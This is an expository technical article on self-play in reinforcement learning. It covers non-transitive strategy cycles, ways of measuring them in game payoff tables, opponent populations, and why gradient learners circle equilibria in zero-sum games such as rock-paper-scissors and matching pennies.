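# Self-play training: strategy cycles, opponent populations and the weaknesses that remain

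## Games, policies and training by self-play

In self-play, a game-playing agent learns by playing against copies of itself, versions saved earlier in training, or a population of other agents that are learning at the same time, rather than from human experts or a fixed opponent. Programs trained this way have surpassed the best human players at Go and chess, and researchers have applied the method to poker, video games and language models. Reinforcement learning provides methods for improving the agent, and game theory provides concepts for judging whether it has improved.

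### Reinforcement learning and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. It observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it can expect, without a teacher to supply the right action. Often the reward comes only at the end, as with a win or a loss in a board game, and the learning algorithm has to divide credit and blame among dozens of earlier moves. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, named this difficulty as one reason reinforcement learning had until then solved few large practical problems.

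An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network today, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. A policy can be deterministic or random. In game theory, a pure strategy fixes one choice, while a mixed strategy chooses at random among several pure strategies, each with an assigned probability.

To one player in a game, the other player is part of the environment. Murphy (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that a trainer can therefore reuse ordinary single-agent algorithms for games. However, this environment changes whenever the opponent's policy changes.

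### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Most of the theory of self-play concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. These games differ in what the players know. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a game as having perfect information if only one player moves at a time and each player knows the current state, the full history of moves and the possible outcomes. Go meets this definition, but Texas Hold'em poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds private cards.

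Kuhn poker, a miniature game with a three-card deck, shows why mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random, matter so much in games with hidden information. Each player antes one chip and receives one card from Jack, Queen and King, and there is a single round of betting. A player with the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, and so must play the same way in both situations. If a player bets only with the King, the opponent can fold to every bet. The player can prevent this by sometimes betting with the Jack as a bluff, but the bluffs must be random or the opponent will learn to predict them.

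A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
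|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, then paper scores $r - s$ on average, scissors $p - r$, and rock $s - p$. These scores sum to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can be exploited. They are all zero only when $r = p = s = 1/3$. Uniform random play by both sides is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium.

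An equilibrium policy is safe, but it doesn't necessarily win as much as possible against a given opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play breaks even on average against both a champion and someone who always throws rock, even though always playing paper would beat the rock player every round.

### Exploitability

How far is a policy from that kind of safety? The usual measure is exploitability, the average score that a best-responding opponent gets against the policy, taken over both seats. Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected score of player 1 when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$; player 2 then scores $-J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. The formula that Murphy gives is equivalent to

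$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{B_1 + B_2}{2}, \qquad B_1 = \max_{\mu} J(\mu, \pi_2), \qquad B_2 = \max_{\nu} \left[-J(\pi_1, \nu)\right].$$

Here $B_1$ is the payoff player 1 gets by best-responding to $\pi_2$, and $B_2$ is the payoff player 2 gets by best-responding to $\pi_1$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the result is zero exactly when $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

If both seats play "always rock", the best response is paper, which wins every time, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1 and the exploitability is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, the worst possible value in this game. If both seats play uniformly, every response scores 0 on average, so the exploitability is 0. If both seats play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is paper, which earns ½ − ¼ = ¼ on average, so the exploitability is ¼.

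A policy's score against itself shows none of this, because any policy playing its own copy in a symmetric zero-sum game averages zero, however weak it is, if the copies share the seats equally. "Always rock" draws every round against itself, and two uniform players also average a draw. Exploitability is more informative, but measuring it requires a best response, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. Researchers can instead train an opponent by reinforcement learning. That opponent may miss the best attack, so its score gives only a lower bound on the true exploitability.

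### The plain self-play loop

In plain self-play, the agent trains only against the current version of its own policy. In a symmetric game, one network can play both sides. In Murphy's chess example, the input lists the player's own pieces first and the opponent's second, so swapping the two lists lets the same policy move for the other side.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) summarize the method in a few lines in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They write $\phi(v, w)$ for the score of policy $v$ against policy $w$, with wins positive and losses negative, so that $\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$. Their loop is as follows.

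1. Start with some policy $v_1$, for instance a network with random weights.
2. At step $t$, take the current policy $v_t$ as the opponent.
3. Search for a new policy $v_{t+1}$ that scores higher against $v_t$ than $v_t$ itself does. Reinforcement learning, gradient methods and evolutionary search can all do this job.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds and return $v_{T+1}$.

Since $v_t$ scores exactly zero against itself, any improvement in step 3 means that $v_{t+1}$ beats $v_t$. The loop never compares $v_{t+1}$ with $v_{t-1}$ or any older version. A trainer who runs it assumes that beating the newest version means beating all the earlier ones.

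That inference is sound in a transitive game, which Balduzzi and colleagues define as one where every policy has a rating $f$ and the score between two policies is the difference of their ratings, $\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$. If each new policy beats the one before it, ratings rise at every step, so the newest policy $v_{t+1}$ beats all its ancestors back to $v_1$. The inference can fail in a non-transitive game, where A can beat B and B can beat C while A fails to beat C. No set of ratings can describe such a result.

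Rock-paper-scissors breaks the chain at once. Begin with "always rock" and let step 3 return an exact best response each time.

| Step | Newest policy | Score against the previous policy | Score against the one before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | always paper | +1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | always scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | always rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |
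| 5 | always paper | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The loop never ends, and every round produces a policy that decisively beats its predecessor. A training log that recorded only those matches would appear to show steady progress, even though exploitability stays at its maximum throughout. From step 3 on, each new policy also loses to the policy from two steps before, a small case of what researchers call forgetting. An equal mixture of the three policies is the equilibrium, although no single policy in the sequence is close to it. Taking smaller steps does not reliably help, because learners that follow the gradient can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

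Murphy states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, whereas with imperfect information it can oscillate and leave a policy that is easy to exploit. To see why, suppose that in every round the learner finds the best move at every position, given how the opponent currently plays. The best choice at the last move of a game does not depend on the opponent, so the learner gets it right in one round. The reply to the second-to-last move is then fixed, so the next round settles that move too. Correct play spreads backwards in this way to the opening. The argument does not apply to rock-paper-scissors, because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own.

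The guarantee depends on covering every position, but a neural network trained on a finite number of games encounters only a tiny fraction of the positions in Go, mostly those its own style of play produces. The guarantee therefore does not extend to such a network, and cycles among imperfect policies remain possible even where perfect play would have none.

### From checkers to AlphaZero

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. His first attempts, in which one program learned while playing both sides, did poorly, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula after each move, while Beta kept its formula fixed for the whole game and received Alpha's whenever Alpha won. TD-Gammon, which Tesauro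 built for backgammon in the early 1990s, went back to a single learner, a neural network that started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, against 50 or 60 in normal human play, yet after 200,000 games a version that saw only the raw board had reached a strong intermediate level. A later version with hand-designed features lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Success in Go came much later, with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In its training loop, as Plaat (2020) describes it in *Learning to Play*, a look-ahead search guided by the network finds better moves than the network alone would, the network trains on those moves and on the results of the games,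 and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo after 4.9 million games in three days. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

All of these are games of perfect information (in backgammon, both players see the dice), the kind for which plain self-play has the strongest theoretical support. Their success is therefore weak evidence that it would work in poker or StarCraft, where players have hidden information.

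### Why trainers use it

The chief attraction is that the opponent always matches the learner's level. A fixed opponent soon stops teaching. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with the Elo model, the rating system familiar from chess, in which the probability that $v$ beats $w$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (f(v) - f(w))}}$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. The learning signal depends on how much $P$ moves when the rating $f(v)$ rises a little, and that slope is proportional to $P(1 - P)$. Between equals it is 0.25. For a learner that already wins 99.9% of its games it is about 0.001, some 250 times weaker. By the same formula a beginner who loses 99.9% of games to a master learns just as slowly. Against its own copy the learner stays where the slope is steepest.

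Plaat describes the result as a curriculum that runs from easy to hard, with trainer and trainee improving together, and credits it with cutting training from weeks or months for AlphaGo to days for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero also replaced AlphaGo's three networks with one, so the curriculum may not explain all of the speedup. A more practical benefit is that self-play needs no human experts, whose games may be scarce and whose opinions may be wrong. Tesauro noted that backgammon masters had abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

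The same independence makes failures hard to diagnose. When a network trained on expert games performs badly, its developers can search the examples for the ones it gets wrong. A self-play system generates its own examples, so, as Plaat observes, there are no known answers to check it against.

### The choices a trainer faces

The first step in setting up self-play is to find out whether the game has cycles and how strong they are among policies of the relevant skill level, because a nearly transitive game may need only the basic self-play loop. The next step is to choose an update rule. Some rules keep the policy circling the equilibrium indefinitely, while others bring the final policy close to it. The trainer then chooses the opponents. The simplest choice is the current copy of the agent, and the alternatives are past checkpoints, a population that grows by adding best responses, or a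 league of agents with different roles. Researchers disagree about when these alternatives are worth the added complexity. The trainer also needs a measure of progress that stays reliable when policies cycle. The win rate against the previous version is unsuitable, because each policy in a cycle can beat the one before it without any overall improvement. The last step is to look for weaknesses in the finished agent by training an opponent against it. This is worthwhile even if no human can beat the agent, since opponents trained this way have defeated superhuman Go programs.

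## Measuring how far a game is cyclic

Almost any game with more than a few moves contains cycles somewhere, so a trainer needs to know how strong they are among the policies that training is likely to produce. The trainer collects $n$ policies, plays every pair many times with each policy taking each seat equally often, and enters the average scores in a table. As before, $\phi(v, w)$ is the score of policy $v$ against policy $w$, here ranging from −1 if $v$ always loses to 1 if it always wins. The table is antisymmetric, meaning that $\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$. Researchers call the table a meta-game when they treat it as a game in which each player's only move is to pick a policy.

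### Splitting scores into skill and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every such table is the sum of two parts. Ratings explain one part completely, and in the other each policy's wins and losses cancel out. They call this a Hodge decomposition, after a similar way of splitting flows in geometry, and the calculation takes three lines.

1. Rate each policy by the average of its row, counting the zero it scores against itself: $f(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_w \phi(v, w)$.
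2. The skill part of each score is the difference in ratings, $f(v) - f(w)$.
3. The cyclic remainder is whatever is left, $\phi(v, w) - [f(v) - f(w)]$.

Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6, and C beats A by 0.2. A's rating is the average of its row, (0 + 0.6 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.133. B's rating is 0 and C's is −0.133.

| Match | Score | Skill part | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
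| B against C | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| C against A | 0.2 | −0.267 | 0.467 |

The remainder is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.467. The sum of squared entries measures the size of each part. This sum is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.76 for the scores and 3 × 0.467² = 0.653 for the remainder, so about 86% of the squared score is cyclic and the other 14% comes from skill. The shares always add up to 100% because the two parts are orthogonal. If you multiply them entry by entry and add the products, each rating is multiplied by a row total of the remainder, and those totals are all zero, so the sum is zero.

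These figures depend on the chosen policies as much as on the game. Removing C leaves a table that is 100% skill, as any table of two policies must be. Entering C twice instead changes the ratings to 0.05 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.1 for each C. B now ranks above A, although none of the policies plays differently. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a policy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the sample only partly captures.

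A remainder also doesn't prove that a cycle exists. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, there is no cycle, yet the ratings are 0.667, 0 and −0.667, and 11% of the squared score is in the remainder. In a long ladder, where each policy always beats every policy below it, this share approaches one third. This happens because scores stop at 1, so A cannot beat C by twice as much as it beats B. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, stress this difference between a game without cycles and one whose scores add up along the ladder. Replacing each win probability $P$ with its log odds, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, removes the false remainder if the Elo formula holds exactly, but log odds are infinite for a policy that always wins.

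It therefore helps to count cycles directly. One can count three-way cycles by building a matrix with a 1 wherever the row policy beats the column policy and a 0 elsewhere, then cubing it. Each number on the diagonal of the result is the number of three-way cycles through that policy. This method fails for longer cycles because higher powers also count routes that visit the same policy twice. No known algorithm efficiently finds the longest cycle in a large table.

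Such counts are sensitive to chance. Over a hundred games without draws, the score between two evenly matched policies has a standard error of about 0.1. C's win over A by 0.2, which closes the cycle in the example, would then be only two standard errors from an even score. Four hundred games per pair would halve the standard error.

### The disc game

The disc game is the standard example of a purely cyclic game with infinitely many policies. A policy is a point in a flat disc centred on the origin, and the score is

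$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1 = |v|\,|w| \sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the counterclockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. A policy away from the centre beats every opponent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise. For each opponent $w$ there is an opposite point $-w$ against which $v$ gets exactly the opposite score. Every policy therefore averages zero over the whole disc, all ratings are equal, and the cyclic share is 100%. Any three points spaced evenly around the centre form a game of rock-paper-scissors, which becomes more decisive the farther out they lie.

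In a disc of radius 1, the best response to any policy away from the centre is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise. Self-play with exact best responses therefore moves the learner a quarter turn at each step, and once on the rim it returns to the same point every four steps. On the rim, each new policy beats its predecessor by the maximum score of 1, draws with the policy two steps back, and loses by 1 to the policy three steps back.

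Exploitability in this game equals a policy's distance from the centre, because the best response to $v$ scores $|v|$. The centre is the equilibrium and draws against every policy. A learner that starts near the centre therefore gets worse, because its first best response moves it to the rim, where it stays at maximum exploitability however long it trains.

Yet a sample of policies from this game can look perfectly ordered. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a finite set of disc policies either contains no cycles or forms one cycle that includes every policy. The set is cyclic if the centre of the disc lies inside the polygon formed by the policies' points. If all the points lie to one side of the centre, the policies can be ranked from best to worst. A trainer whose checkpoints covered less than half a turn around the centre would see only this ranking and conclude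 that plain self-play was safe.

Bertrand and colleagues also use their result to test real data. The log odds in any table can be written as a sum of disc games, of which at most one is free of cycles. They fit the largest of these components and check whether the policies surround the centre. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) explains that an older method first subtracts Elo ratings and fits disc components only to what remains, which relies on skill differences adding up.

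### The spinning-top hypothesis

Real games lie between purely transitive games, where the more skilled policy always wins, and purely cyclic ones. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and the width at each height stands for how many policies of that skill beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few policies lose to everyone. The middle is wide because many styles of play counter one another, and the top narrows again as skill comes to matter more than style. They call games with this shape Games of Skill, and reason that people stick with a game only if practice improves their results and there are different styles to explore.

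Their formal argument concerns the wide middle. They call a game $n$-bit communicative if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. They prove that for any table of wins and losses among $2^n$ policies (rounded down), including one that describes an enormous cycle, such a game contains policies that produce those results. The proof constructs these policies by giving each one a number, which it encodes in binary in its opening moves. Once two policies have identified each other, they look up the result in a shared table and play it out, with one losing on purpose if necessary.

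In tic-tac-toe, players can send each other 5.58 bits through their moves, enough to produce any payoff table for 47 policies. In Go, each player can fill one half of the board, and the order in which they place their 180 stones can carry at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. Ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft allow 36,000 bits if players make 60 tiny movements a second. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move ends the game.

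This proves that huge cycles exist, but the policies in them are absurd, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that they are weak and that people are unlikely to play them. The theorem doesn't cover the narrow top, which is the part that matters to a trainer. For tic-tac-toe, they calculated the bound for players who look ahead a fixed number of moves, and it falls rapidly as the players search deeper. But it is a lower bound on the length of the longest cycle, and it can be far too low. In a toy game of their own, the bound guarantees a table of only four policies, while the actual groups of mutually cycling policies contain as many as 40.

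### Width and population size

If the hypothesis holds, the width of the top determines how many opponents a learner needs. Czarnecki and colleagues begin with an idealized game whose policies fall into layers. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, and all cycles stay within a layer. The trainer keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new policy that beats all the current ones. The new policy cannot come from a layer below the best member's. Once the population contains every policy in the best member's layer, the new policy must come from a higher layer, because any policy from the same layer would have to beat itself.

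This process is certain to reach the top if the population is as large as the widest layer. Once some member has climbed past the widest layer, a population as large as that member's layer is enough. A learner that starts out strong, because it imitates human experts or uses look-ahead search, can therefore manage with fewer opponents. Nobody can calculate the required population size in advance, because finding the width of the layers means searching the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

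Policies in real games don't form such neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues measure width by Nash clustering. They find an equilibrium of the meta-game and group the policies that have positive probability in it as the top cluster. They then remove those policies and repeat the process with the rest until none are left. When a table has several equilibria, they use the one that spreads probability most evenly, which they say may make the top look wider than necessary. The size of a cluster measures how cyclic the game is at that level.

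In the three-policy example, the equilibrium plays A and C with probability 3/7 each and B with probability 1/7, so all three belong to a single cluster. The ladder in which A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, splits into three clusters of one policy each. Clustering therefore avoids the false 11% cyclic share that the Hodge decomposition gives for the ladder. Clusters also keep a weaker form of the guarantee for layers. If a population contains an entire cluster, any new policy that beats every member must come from a stronger cluster.

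### The games tested, and what sampling can do to the shape

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine tables. Eight came from small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it where completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth held the scores of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In all nine, the widest clusters were at middling strength.

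They then used the tables to simulate learning. Each population began with the weakest policies, and at each step the weakest policy that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest policies in almost every experiment. No size was large enough in the disc game, but a single policy was enough in a table generated from Elo ratings.

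Some games did not have this shape. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several fields, the clusters kept growing as play improved, because a strong player has to divide them unpredictably. Kuhn poker seemed to behave similarly. This exception is important for training because it suggests that cycles may be worst among the best policies in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

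The evidence from the board games depends heavily on how Czarnecki and colleagues chose the policies. Tic-tac-toe alone has about $10^{567}$ deterministic policies, and they sampled 2,000 per game, all of them search programs with different depths and random seeds. Of these, 900 were trying to lose, which accounts for much of the lower half of the spinning top. The sampling may also narrow the upper half. A program picks a random move when its search doesn't reach the end of the game, so on a tiny board a deep searcher can produce the same policy with all fifty seeds. The researchers deleted such duplicates.

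During AlphaStar's training, new agents learned to beat old ones, so the earliest agents look as if they were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the table reflects this training and not necessarily StarCraft II itself.

Czarnecki and colleagues also show that random numbers can produce the spinning-top shape. If each policy's skill is drawn from a bell curve, and the score between two policies is their difference in skill plus random noise for that pair, the widest clusters appear at middling skill. Most policies are there, so noise can most easily reverse the small differences between them and create cycles. The paper offers this as a simple model of a Game of Skill. Finding a spinning top therefore doesn't show that the game's rules produced the shape. Better evidence comes from a toy game with only 161 policies, which still has the shape when every policy is included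 rather than a sample.

### Chess and Xiangqi players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied human games because search programs may not play like people. They drew on over a billion game records from two online servers, Lichess and FICS. From Lichess they sampled 120,000 games a month, or about 1.4 million a year, from 2013 to 2020. They sorted players into bins by rating and treated each bin as one policy. The score between two bins was the average result, with each side playing White half the time. The size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles both peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, in every year and on both servers.

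Most players are also at this level, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that its many counter-strategies may be why players get stuck there. In Czarnecki and colleagues' learning simulation, populations of 50 or more bins converged.

At least part of the peak has a simpler explanation. If the sample had no games between two bins for a given choice of colours, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score that the ratings predicted. Predicted scores alone can never form a cycle, and gaps are most likely at the extremes, where players are scarce. The same peak appears every year, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the same rule filled the gaps each time. Using bins is also a problem, because a cycle among three of them requires a lower-rated group to outscore a higher-rated one, which can happen by chance when the two are close. Averaging over each bin also hides real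 cycles between individual styles. The figure of 50 is therefore a poor guide to how many checkpoints a chess program needs.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using just over 10,000 games from the website PlayOK. Clusters were again largest at middle ratings, though the paper gives no exact range, and three-way cycles were most common among bins with average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6. The second pattern is partly arithmetic, because a three-way cycle through a policy needs one opponent that it beats and another that beats it. With 100 opponents, a policy that beats 50 can be in up to 50 × 50 = 2,500 three-way cycles, but one that beats 95 can be in no more than 95 × 5 = 475. Any plot of cycles against win rate is therefore likely to peak near the middle.

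Bertrand and colleagues tested the top of the chess scale more directly, using individual players instead of bins. They used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest component of the table had no cycles. The result was less clear with fewer meetings per pair, which suggests that some apparent cycles in sparse data are noise. StarCraft II tournament results were less orderly than the chess results, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits a narrow top, but it leaves open whether the middle is wide, because the data included no average players.

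None of these human records shows what happens during self-play. Li and colleagues provide a little direct evidence from three successive agents that an AlphaZero-style program produced while learning Xiangqi. In matches of at least 100 games, the first agent beat the second with probability 0.62, and the second beat the third with probability 0.54. The paper then gives 0.63 for the second agent against the first, which contradicts the first result, so presumably it means that the third beat the first, completing a cycle. Even on that reading, the cycle is plausible but far from established, because 0.54 is within one standard error of an even match if each pair played only 100 games without draws.

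Li and colleagues also used a variant of the PSRO method to train a program called JiangJun. It played against a mixture of policies from a population, in which the latest version replaced the member with the lowest equilibrium probability. They then trained an opponent to attack each program. It won 8.41% of games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the standard AlphaZero version, which suggests that cycles, or at least gaps in what plain self-play covers, matter in Xiangqi even at a high level. However, longer training may account for some of JiangJun's advantage, since its win rate against the AlphaZero version rose from 60% after 227,000 training steps to 85% after 726,000.

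## Why gradient learners circle around an equilibrium

A learner that plays exact best responses in rock-paper-scissors keeps jumping from one pure strategy to the next. Neural networks learn more gradually, because each update moves the parameters a short way along the gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest. In many zero-sum games, two learners that update this way still circle the equilibrium instead of settling, and the simplest update rule makes the circles grow.

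### The game xy

In the simplest example, two players each pick a number, and the score is $f(x, y) = xy$. The player who picks $x$ tries to minimise the score, and the player who picks $y$ tries to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because either player can hold the score at zero by choosing zero.

To improve their own results, the players move $x$ at speed $-y$ and $y$ at speed $x$. Suppose they start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$. Since $x$ is positive, $y$ rises. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ falls, and it keeps falling after it passes zero because $y$ is still positive. With $x$ negative, $y$ falls as well and overshoots in the same way. If both players move continuously, then

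$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = -2xy + 2xy = 0.$$

Their distance from the equilibrium never changes, so they go round a circle, once every $2\pi$ units of time.

A computer has to take separate steps. If both players take a step of size $h$ at the same moment, the new values are

$$x' = x - hy, \qquad y' = y + hx, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

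At $h = 0.1$, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is 2.70 times its initial value, and the distance is 1.64 times its initial value. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this growth geometrically. The continuous path follows a circle, but each step moves along the tangent and so ends outside the circle. Smaller steps stay closer to the circle, but each lap takes more of them.

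| Step size | Steps per lap | Growth of the distance per lap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 63 | 1.37 times |
| 0.01 | 628 | 1.03 times |

Shrinking the steps during training doesn't help either. Every factor $1 + h^2$ is greater than 1, so the distance can only increase. The distance levels off above its starting value if the steps are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and grows without limit if they shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

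If the players take turns updating, their distance from the equilibrium stops growing steadily. When $y$ responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one, $x^2 + y^2 - hxy$ stays constant. From the same start with $h = 0.1$, the distance stays between 0.97 and 1.03. Bailey and colleagues prove more generally that the players remain within bounds and keep returning close to where they began. The players still don't converge to the equilibrium. Plain self-play with one network in both seats can't take turns, because each update changes both players.

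### Imaginary eigenvalues

The circling comes from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the players' velocities change when any parameter changes slightly. In the $xy$ game the velocities are $(-y, x)$, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$. In general, an eigenvalue $-a + bi$ means that a small displacement from the equilibrium shrinks at rate $a$ while it rotates at rate $b$. When a single learner minimises a single function, the Jacobian is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real, so nothing rotates. The $xy$ game is the opposite case, with $a = 0$ and no shrinking at all. A step of size $h$ multiplies the displacement by $1 + h\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For $\lambda = i$ the squared size of that factor is $1 + h^2$, as before.

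*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) extends the calculation to players with many parameters and a score of the form $x^\top A y$. The growth factor becomes $1 + h^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $A$ and measures how strongly each player's gradient depends on the other's parameters.

Some damping is enough to make gradient steps converge. Adding $\frac{a}{2}(x^2 - y^2)$ to the score gives each player a reason to stay near zero and changes the eigenvalues to $-a \pm i$. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derive a limit on the step size that can be written as

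$$h < \frac{2a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

for every eigenvalue. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$ the limit is about 0.2. Without rotation it would be 20, so rotation forces the trainer to take steps a hundred times smaller.

Mescheder and colleagues also looked for rotation in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. Near the equilibrium, most of the eigenvalues they measured were very close to the imaginary axis. On a toy problem with eight clusters of points, the fake data jumped from cluster to cluster under simultaneous gradient steps, and training had not settled after 20,000 updates. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports strong rotation in image-generating networks too. These results are indirect evidence about game-playing agents, but they show that rotation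 also occurs in networks with far more than two parameters.

### Matching pennies

Probabilities are bounded, so an outward spiral among mixed strategies cannot keep growing. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the opponent if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent with probability $q$, the matcher scores $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ on average. This is the $xy$ game confined to a square, with its equilibrium at $p = q = ½$.

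Theorists usually study such games with a family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. The player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, then chooses the mixed strategy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, which typically favours random play. If the penalty is based on entropy, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total (times the step size, when the player moves in steps). This version is called multiplicative weights. In continuous time it becomes the replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the player's average. For matching pennies,

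$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -2q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

The product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant, so every path is a closed loop around the centre. If play starts at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, each player's probability of heads moves back and forth between 10% and 90% forever, and exploitability varies between 0.40 and 0.63.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this circling occurs in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. Almost every path is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between the running totals, which a conserved quantity keeps within bounds. Each player's totals change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's play, so a set of starting points keeps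 its volume as it moves. Poincaré's recurrence theorem shows that a bounded flow that preserves volume must return in this way. The theorem doesn't limit how long the return takes, and in a large game it could take longer than any training run.

If no equilibrium uses all the actions, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and circle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic. The penalty cannot prevent the circling, because it only smooths the players' response to the total scores, in which old scores keep their full weight. The regularised updates that do converge apply a penalty to the scores themselves.

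### Drift to the boundary and chaos

When learning happens in discrete steps, the players spiral outwards, as in the $xy$ game. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that multiplicative weights moves away from any equilibrium that uses all the actions and towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. This holds even if the players use different step sizes, and for some step sizes that decrease over time. Close to the centre of matching pennies, the log odds of $p$ and $q$ follow the $xy$ equations almost exactly, so their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by the same factor of $1 + h^2$ per step. Near the boundary, at least one player is almost deterministic, and exploitability lies between about ½ and 1.

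Noise has a similar effect. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, add random shocks to the continuous rules and find that play drifts towards the boundary on average instead of recurring. Reinforcement learning estimates scores from a limited number of games, so training is likely to involve noise as well as separate steps.

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) shows that multiplicative weights is also chaotic. With small fixed steps, a cloud of starting points expands exponentially in the space of running totals while play stays away from the boundary. Each total changes by only a limited amount per step, so the exponential expansion cannot last long, and some points must approach the boundary. The only exceptions are trivial games in which each player has an action that is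 best whatever the other does.

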